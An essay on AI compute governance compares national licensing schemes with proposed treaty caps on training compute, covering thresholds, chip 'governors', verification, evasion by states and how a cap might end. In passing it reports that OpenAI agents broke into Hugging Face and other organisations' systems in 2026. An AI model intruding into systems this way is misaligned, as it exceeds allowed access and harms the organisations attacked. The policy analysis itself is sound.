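In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes between AI that governments must manage and AI that they must prohibit. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he argues that each country can manage ordinary powerful systems with its own rules, but that the prohibition on superintelligence must be international because developers could move abroad to escape a national one.

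Aguirre would have countries adopt these compute rules:

- Above 10^25 FLOP of training, or 10^18 FLOP/s when running a model, companies would report their compute to a regulator.
- Above 10^27 FLOP of training, or 10^20 FLOP/s when running a model, the activity would be illegal.

The reports would begin as good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, chips would produce cryptographic proof of how much computing they had done. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same four figures but describe the lower pair as the start of a "licensing regime". That description fits the speed figure, because Aguirre would require large linked clusters above it to get regular permission to keep computing. But a training run above 10^25 FLOP would, on size alone, only have to be registered with a regulator.

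Aguirre's licences depend on what a model can do. The essay's *Appendixes* sort models into tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers have no duties before training a model strong in only one. A model strong in two must be on a national register, and for a model strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety and security plan before training starts. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have counted as strong in all three. Developers have to predict a model's tier before it exists, a difficulty that made compute thresholds attractive.

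The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) sorted models into levels based on Anthropic's safety policy. One level required "registration with national authority" in the country with jurisdiction over the laboratory, and audits wherever people could use the model. Aguirre's 2025 tiers repeat much of that wording. His plan for a global cap also presents its American registration rule as a stronger version of the reporting rule in Biden's executive order. Miotti and Wasil, by contrast, cited no American licensing bill as a precedent in 2023.

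Aguirre sketches four steps from national rules to a treaty:

1. The US government asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American chips to stop planning runs above 10^27 FLOP. It can withdraw the request if other countries refuse to do the same.
2. Within about a year, American companies register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers add controls to their hardware.
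3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency like the IAEA, and companies report to it as well as to their own governments.
4. The chips report directly to the agency, which agrees limits with its members that then have legal force in each country.

The hardware controls would enforce the licence through the chips themselves. In a linked cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s), the chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. The governor could be the company that sold them, or several parties who must all agree. It could then stop a state from training large models without anyone entering the state's data centres. For that reason, China might well refuse chips controlled by an American company unless they also needed China's permission to run.

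Aguirre would count all the computing behind a model, including the training of any larger model that generated its training data. Without that rule, a company could train a large model, use its output to train a small one, and report only the computing used for the small one.

He cites a study which found that developers needed 2.5 times less computation each year to reach a given performance in image recognition, and concedes that a compute cap would not be useful for long if the same held for the most advanced AI. He would also support *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as funnelling all frontier development through one international body, but thinks it needs more political will than his own plan.

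### MIRI's narrow band

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the monitoring would work. Before a monitored run starts, the state reports it to an international agency, hands over the training code and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run can go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. The agency can also refuse a run if the state withholds data, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and pause the run if the model behaves worryingly.

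Koopmanschap and Barten classify this as monitoring, but it is closer to a licence than Aguirre's duty to report is, because the developer has to wait for an answer. It also moves the decision from a national regulator to the agency.

MIRI's band is as wide as ControlAI's, with an upper threshold 100 times the lower one, but it covers much smaller training runs. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so its band covers runs costing roughly $10,000 to $1 million. At the same price, ControlAI's would cover runs costing $10 million to $1 billion. MIRI's agency would therefore spend its time on projects that matter little to the largest companies.

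MIRI expects the agency's examiners mainly to check that a run uses no algorithms invented after the treaty began, because the treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable. A developer could not get permission for a larger run by having better safeguards. The only exceptions are for particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and they need approval from two-thirds of the agency's council. In the version on the book's website, that means 10 of 15 states, and neither the United States nor China has a veto. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the two countries are the council's only initial members.

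The owner of an existing model could keep selling it but could do little to improve it. Any further training of a model made before the treaty counts as "post-training", which is capped at 10^23 FLOP. The company with 16,000 H100s would reach that cap in under two hours. The draft also fixes a flaw in the 2023 treaty, which counted only operations on 32-bit numbers. MIRI counts operations in whatever format the developer uses or converts them to 16-bit operations, whichever gives the higher total.

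MIRI compares choosing a threshold to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP might achieve what takes between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

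A reader of MIRI's explanation warned that politicians would see the figure as extreme, because the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's 100 times higher. The reader suspected that those thresholds were based on political feasibility rather than safety analysis. MIRI agreed in its reply that its own work could help with the safety analysis.

The notes to the draft on the book's website advise against smaller first steps that would only keep the option of a halt open. The paper *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines how governments could keep that option open, and takes MIRI's thresholds as the rules they would need to be able to impose. Each country would apply the rules at home and accept international checks. On that view, a national register of chips or training runs is useful even if the government never refuses anyone a licence.

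### How a speed limit backs up a total

Officials can estimate the combined speed of the chips in a building, although they cannot see a training run's total compute by looking at the building. Dividing a forbidden total by that speed gives the shortest time in which anyone there could reach the total.

ControlAI's compute licence begins at 10^17 FLOP/s and its training licence at 10^25 FLOP. A data centre just below the first threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to do a run that requires a training licence, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. Under Biden's reporting rules, by contrast, a data centre at a tenth of the speed threshold could finish a reportable run in four months without anyone having to report the data centre.

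The table shows how long a site just at each plan's lower speed threshold would need to reach that plan's two thresholds for training.

| Plan | Speed at which a site comes under control | Time to reach the lower training threshold | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 3 years (10^25 FLOP) | 317 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 116 days (10^25 FLOP) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) |
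| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (16 H100s) | 7 days (10^22 FLOP) | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |

Under MIRI's draft, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could secretly do a training run large enough to require monitoring within a week, but would need two years to reach the banned size. MIRI thinks such a long run might be detected.

Aguirre's higher speed limit, 10^20 FLOP/s, instead applies to running a finished model, and is meant to stop an AI system from thinking too fast for people to follow. At that speed a training run would take about 116 days to reach the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but the limit would not stop a company from training on a faster data centre and reaching the ceiling in a month. Inspectors would have to rely on the governor's control of the chips to stop the run in time. Koopmanschap and Barten put Aguirre's figure in the same row as a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s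 from *A Narrow Path*, at which a run of 10^27 FLOP would take three years.

A developer could also divide a run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 99 H100s each would all fall below ControlAI's speed threshold, yet together they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days if the developer could link them efficiently. ControlAI does not specify in its briefs whether such sites should be counted together. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work on the same task.

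All of this assumes that officials can find the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, because larger ones need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

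A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's ceiling in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to pass Aguirre's. The lower ceiling is therefore much harder to enforce, and MIRI concedes that officials probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. A determined state might evade even a high ceiling, since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100s. A site that large could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

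### One training run under every scheme

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model to sell in the United States and Europe. It runs its 16,000 H100s for five weeks, using about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and spends less than $1 billion. The model does well on expert tests but cannot work for long without supervision. The table gives the strictest duty each scheme would impose on the training run, excluding duties that begin at release. It omits the congressional bills of 2026, many of whose terms were still unsettled in early December. It includes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), another proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

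| Scheme | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **National** | | |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Licence | It covers models like GPT-4, though it does not specify whether the licence must come before training |
| Hadfield and colleagues' registry, 2023 | Register | The run is larger than GPT-4's, but the penalty applies only if the company deploys the model unregistered |
| Biden's order and the proposed quarterly rule, 2023–24 | No duty | The run is below 10^26 FLOP and the data centre is below 10^20 FLOP/s |
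| Romney group's framework and bill, 2024 | No duty | Both begin at 10^26 FLOP |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Licence | The company must register at 10^24 FLOP and would almost certainly need a permit once the model scored 80% on an official test |
| Center for AI Policy's revised bill, 2025 | No duty | Developers that spend less than $1 billion on training are exempt |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) and SB 53 | No duty | Both begin at 10^26 FLOP |
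| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | No duty | It begins at 10^26 FLOP |
| Trump's order, 2026 | No duty | The order is voluntary, though officials may restrict the finished model |
| EU AI Act | Notify | The run is above 10^25 FLOP, so the company must tell the Commission and manage the model's risks |
| Labour's proposal, 2023 | Licence | Developers would need one before working on advanced AI, which Labour did not define |
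| Avin's blueprint, 2023 | Licence | This assumes that the company rates the model as high-risk; a very high rating would mean a ban |
| Britain, December 2026 | No duty | Testing by the AI Security Institute is voluntary |
| ControlAI's briefs, 2025 | Licence | The run is above 10^25 FLOP, and the data centre needs a licence too |
| **International** | | |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Banned | The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP |
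| Bilge's treaty, 2023 | Banned | The run is twice the absolute ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Licence | A certified national regulator licenses runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Belfield, 2024 | No duty | Notification begins at 10^26 FLOP |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Unsettled | They propose audits and possible pauses above a threshold but give no figure |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 edition | Licence | The run is between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP |
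| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Register | The run is above 10^25 FLOP and the model is strong in two of three abilities; the chips also need the governor's permission |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Banned | Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Banned | The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP |

If the company made the run four times larger, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, most of the American rules and proposals would treat it differently. Biden's rules would have required a report, the Romney group's framework would have required notice before training, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would require government tests. Among the international plans, only Belfield's would clearly treat it differently, by requiring notification, which the smaller run would not need. Scholefield and colleagues would still have to choose a threshold.

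A smaller run is a bigger problem for building a treaty on national licences. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a run would not need ControlAI's training licence, but MIRI's treaty would ban it. If a government set up ControlAI's regulator and then joined MIRI's treaty, every run large enough to need a training licence would already be illegal, and the regulator's training examiners would have no work. The regulator would also list only data centres with at least 100 chips, so it would miss most of the small clusters that the treaty requires the government to find.

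## What is lost when a national licence becomes a treaty obligation?

A government could match its licensing law to a stricter treaty by lowering its thresholds in one amendment, but other parts of a licence are harder to carry over into a treaty. A licensed company answers to a state with courts and police, an official can examine its particular model, and the licence usually expires on a known date. A state that accepts a cap on training compute answers only to other states. The cap is based only on the compute used to train a model, and governments have to agree on when it ends. These differences lead to six objections, some of which have much better replies than others.

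### No court above the states

A licence works because the government that issues it can search the offices of a company that ignores it, fine the company and prosecute its executives. The members of a treaty have no government above them, so a treaty that copies a licensing law copies its duties without the power to enforce them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts much of this. Finke imagines a compute limit signed by the NATO countries and China, and assumes that no member can switch off another's AI development. The great powers would then face only minor material pressure to comply, and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation has a mixed record of keeping countries to their treaties. North Korea is the only country to have left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Russia's then president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted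 a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and many members of the Paris climate agreement appear to be breaking parts of it.

A treaty also weakens the power to collect evidence. A national regulator can demand a company's electricity bills, whereas foreign inspectors depend on the state they are investigating. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that another country can use satellites without permission, but needs access to the airspace to fly aircraft and the local utility's help to get power records. Their paper does not address how the other members should respond to a violation once it is detected.

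However, states keep some agreements that no court enforces. Each government joins a cap because it wants its rivals to stay below the limit, and it knows that they may stop complying if it cheats. This can work if the others detect cheating in time to respond, which is far more likely if a hidden site would need years to exceed the cap than if it would need about a day.

The other members could withhold advanced chips from a member that cheats, though this is a weak threat against a country that makes its own. Finke mentions a more drastic design in which members collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. That would come close to a regulator's power to revoke a licence. But it might also let a government shut down a rival's data centres during an unrelated dispute, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting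 that soon.

### Armies and secret laboratories

Governments usually exempt their own defence projects from the licensing rules they write for companies. The exemption relies on a government's trust in itself, which its rivals do not share, and its military models may be the ones they fear most. A cap therefore has to cover military projects to be worth signing, but that means letting foreigners inspect some of a state's most secret buildings. If the major powers refuse, they will sign only a cap that leaves out military projects.

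*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how states may keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to include them in any count. A state that keeps inspectors out of those buildings may also keep them out of its classified research programmes. Excluding inspectors does damage even if the state has no secret programme, because its rivals need to know that it has none. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

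States have accepted numerical limits on their armed forces before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships and the calibre of their guns, including on ships not yet built. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 set detailed rules for checking American and Soviet nuclear forces.

Inspectors can count ships and missiles more easily than calculations, but they may not need to see the calculations. As a last resort, a state could disconnect its chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power. A defence ministry might agree to this for spare chips, but would be unlikely to do so for the chips that run its intelligence analysis.

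Evidence from outside the military would help too. Very few factories make advanced chips, so a secret data centre would have to obtain chips that the manufacturers' records show going elsewhere. Few researchers can push the most advanced AI forward, and their colleagues might notice if a group of them vanished into a government programme. Neither tracking chips nor watching researchers would give certainty. Several members of the naval treaty broke it, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

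Some plans would exempt one international laboratory from the cap, which makes the cap harder to defend to generals. An international staff doesn't obviously make a training run safe if it is too dangerous for an army, and armies will ask why they cannot carry out runs that are safe enough for the laboratory.

### Regulators under political control

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators independent enough of politicians to stop training runs, permanently cancel licences and even dissolve companies. A compute treaty would have to include China, where regulators work under the Communist Party. So even if every country passed the same licensing law, China's regulators might stop only the runs the Party wanted stopped.

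Local politics adds to the problem because the Party rewards local officials partly for economic growth, and an AI laboratory or large data centre brings investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in industrial provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspectors. Provinces that compete for AI companies have a similar reason to delay an inspection or alter a report.

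Companies could exploit this too. Chinese regulators tend to enforce technology rules in campaigns that follow political priorities, and many firms have weak internal compliance teams. A laboratory might train several models just under the threshold, pass an audit and then try to combine them. This could happen anywhere, but it is more likely where nobody inside the company can object.

China's civil nuclear regulators also sit inside Party-led ministries, yet they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the arrangement has a good reputation. A treaty could therefore require competence and outside checks instead of independence. It could require central inspectors, as the pollution campaign eventually did. It could also offer equipment and training, which would put foreign experts near local sites without accusing anyone. The Party committees inside Chinese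 companies might make enforcement stricter if the leadership wanted that.

China's leadership might stop wanting the treaty, and as China makes more of its own advanced chips, it loses less by leaving. American regulators are not reliably independent either, since the Trump administration held back models in 2026 without published criteria.

Political control of the regulator weakens a cap less than a licence, because foreign inspectors can count chips without relying on the regulator's judgement. It is therefore a stronger argument against a treaty that relies on national licences, such as the certification plan by Trager and his co-authors, than against a fixed cap.

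### Compute as a measure of danger

Under most licensing schemes, compute only determines who has to apply for a licence. If compute is a poor measure of danger, the official who examines the model can correct many of the resulting mistakes, but a cap does not include that examination.

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but even they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose.

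Hooker (2024) is harsher in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and saying that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number. Small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), easily outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This shows that size alone is a poor guide to capability, but it is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a small model can train on far more text, which also takes compute.

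Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less meaningful every year. *The Closing Window* gives estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. At the high end, methods would improve that much in under a year.

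Developers have also moved compute to later stages of training, which a threshold on pre-training misses. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the long first run on text and other data, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Under a cap that counted only pre-training, a company could stop just below the limit and then do unlimited reinforcement learning. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used in everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, which is a better rule for a treaty. MIRI's draft caps the later training separately.

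The compute used to run a finished model is harder to regulate. Ansari (2026) gives an illustration in *Beyond Training* in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts at each problem. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) expresses doubt that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute, though it also describes a case where performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. If a threshold covered the compute used to run a model, whether the model crossed it would depend on how each customer used it.

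A national government can regulate the use of models through the companies that host them. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control a model in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically capable state running the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked only seven of them, but the conclusion is plausible because a state can run a model on machines that no outsider sees. Regulating use through hosting companies would therefore work as a backup for a national law but largely fail for a treaty.

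Caps could also encourage the research that undermines them. In their commentary *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, warn that compute thresholds may steer developers towards methods that need less compute. Developers might also stop training just under the line and release models with more errors than a longer run would have left. Under a licensing system, a company can apply for a licence to train above the threshold. Under a cap, better methods are the only lawful way to improve, so every company has a reason to look for them. For this reason, Finke expects AI to keep advancing under a compute limit.

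#### Filters, revisions and safety margins

Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve as a first filter, partly because outsiders can check it without seeing the company's secrets. Regulators would use it to select models for testing, then choose safeguards based on the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a badly placed threshold does little harm when it only triggers registration, because the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork.

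This is a good defence of registration and licensing, but not of a permanent cap. Heim and Koessler say compute alone should generally not determine what a developer must do. They accept compute-based precautions if regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary, so a cap fits their argument only as a temporary measure.

The other common reply is to revise the threshold regularly. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, and evidence that models are harmless or that society has adapted to them as a reason to raise it. Hooker would have the threshold adjust automatically each year to a percentile of the models that developers release, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile suits a filter but not a cap, because a cap determines which models developers can release. The other measures are hard to verify abroad. Scholefield and colleagues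 note that the campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its proposed threshold but admits that this part may be hard to enforce.

Governments would have to negotiate each change to a treaty cap, and they would face growing pressure to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A national licensing authority with that many applicants could hire more examiners or raise its threshold. Under an international cap, the developers of those models would lobby for a higher limit while better algorithms made a lower one necessary.

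A more convincing defence of a low ceiling is MIRI's, which treats it as a wide safety margin rather than a line between dangerous and harmless models. This answers the complaint that compute thresholds catch too much, but not the complaint that they catch too little, so MIRI would also restrict research into better algorithms. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which ordinary licensing laws do not require. It concedes that this would fail if researchers moved to uncooperative countries, and would work far less well if AI systems did the research.

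### The models that already exist

A licensing law can start with the next training run, but a low cap also has to deal with models that companies have already trained. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models of about GPT-4's scale, roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 20 times a ceiling of 10^24. A treaty with that ceiling would either ban those models, taking away products that millions of people use, or permit them, leaving the world with models that are too large to train under the treaty's own limit.

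A ban would also be almost impossible to check. The most capable open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, so no inspector could confirm that a company had deleted every copy. *The Closing Window* points out that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. Inspectors would therefore have to find far smaller groups of chips to stop its use than to stop its training.

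MIRI would permit existing models and restrict further training. This is reasonable if no existing model can cause a catastrophe, as *The Closing Window* assumes. That assumption looked safer before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If a model that could cause a catastrophe existed when a treaty began, governments would have to monitor its use, and the treaty would need the controls on running models that Ansari found inadequate against states.

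Permission also creates a loophole through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can produce comparable capabilities with much less compute. A developer could therefore use a permitted model to train a better one under the cap. Aguirre's rule of counting all the compute behind a model would close this loophole, though it would put any model distilled from a GPT-4-sized one over 10^24 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act already covers models that developers distil from the largest ones. Inspectors would still need to know where a model's training data came from, which they could not learn by counting chips.

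The rule would also be unequal, because American and Chinese companies would keep their large models while a country without one could never train its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain with the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, and others have resented it since. Open models reduce the unfairness because anyone can download them.

A high ceiling avoids most of this, which is one reason ControlAI and Aguirre chose 10^27. A low ceiling gets harder to introduce the longer it is delayed, because every new model above it needs another exception.

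### How does a cap end?

A licence can expire without ending the system that issued it. Under Representative Jayapal's plan, for example, a company whose ten-year charter expired would apply for another, and a regulator would review its record. A treaty cap applies to everyone, so the treaty's members have to agree on what would make larger training runs safe. If they cannot, the cap may outlast its usefulness or collapse while it is still needed.

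Arms control offers little help in setting conditions for ending a treaty. Finke examined agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that none lists conditions that, once met, end the whole treaty. Their provisions mainly cover a member that wants to leave early. The United States used such a provision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, set an end date, but Russia suspended its participation before then.

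Each possible condition for lifting a cap has a weakness:

- **A fixed date.** Everyone can tell when it arrives, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies could spend the last year preparing to train the moment the limit ends.
- **A period without AI accidents.** Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one, and good behaviour by small models says little about larger ones.
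- **Agreement among experts.** This could track the risk more closely, but governments may weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the experts.
- **A technical test.** Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When its makers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days.

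Finke's solution is to start the cap and negotiate the conditions for raising it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Once the conditions were met, the members would raise the limit in steps, which is safer than removing it all at once because they could stop if something went wrong.

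A cap that expires unless members extend it is workable, but it favours governments that want it to end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants larger training runs only has to refuse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, but that group would almost certainly include the United States and China, the two states most likely to refuse.

A member could also leave early, after extraordinary events, by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements Finke compares it with, and two months shorter than in Miotti and Wasil's draft. It would give the other members little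 time to find out whether the threat was real and persuade the departing state to stay.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

Some leaders of the companies that a cap would restrict have begun calling for restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development, though Finke reports that they doubted an international agreement was feasible. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In October, former laboratory employees also took their worries to the New York City Council.

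These statements count for more than Altman's support for licensing in 2023, because the companies had seen their own models break into other organisations' systems and OpenAI had paused some of its training. They also fit the case for a treaty, since each company says it would slow down if its competitors did. But only the promise on evaluators was specific, and it resembles a condition in a licence. Neither chief executive committed his company to a limit on training compute. An agreement between the companies to slow down might also break antitrust law, and Senator Hawley has rejected an exemption for them.

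The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than a licence because no court can enforce the companies' promises. President Trump called it "morally binding". He had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The United States and China have made more progress on talking to each other. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. A government that suspected a hidden training run would at least know whom to contact. But the announcement did not commit either country to limit its own training or let the other inspect its data centres, and a cap would need both.
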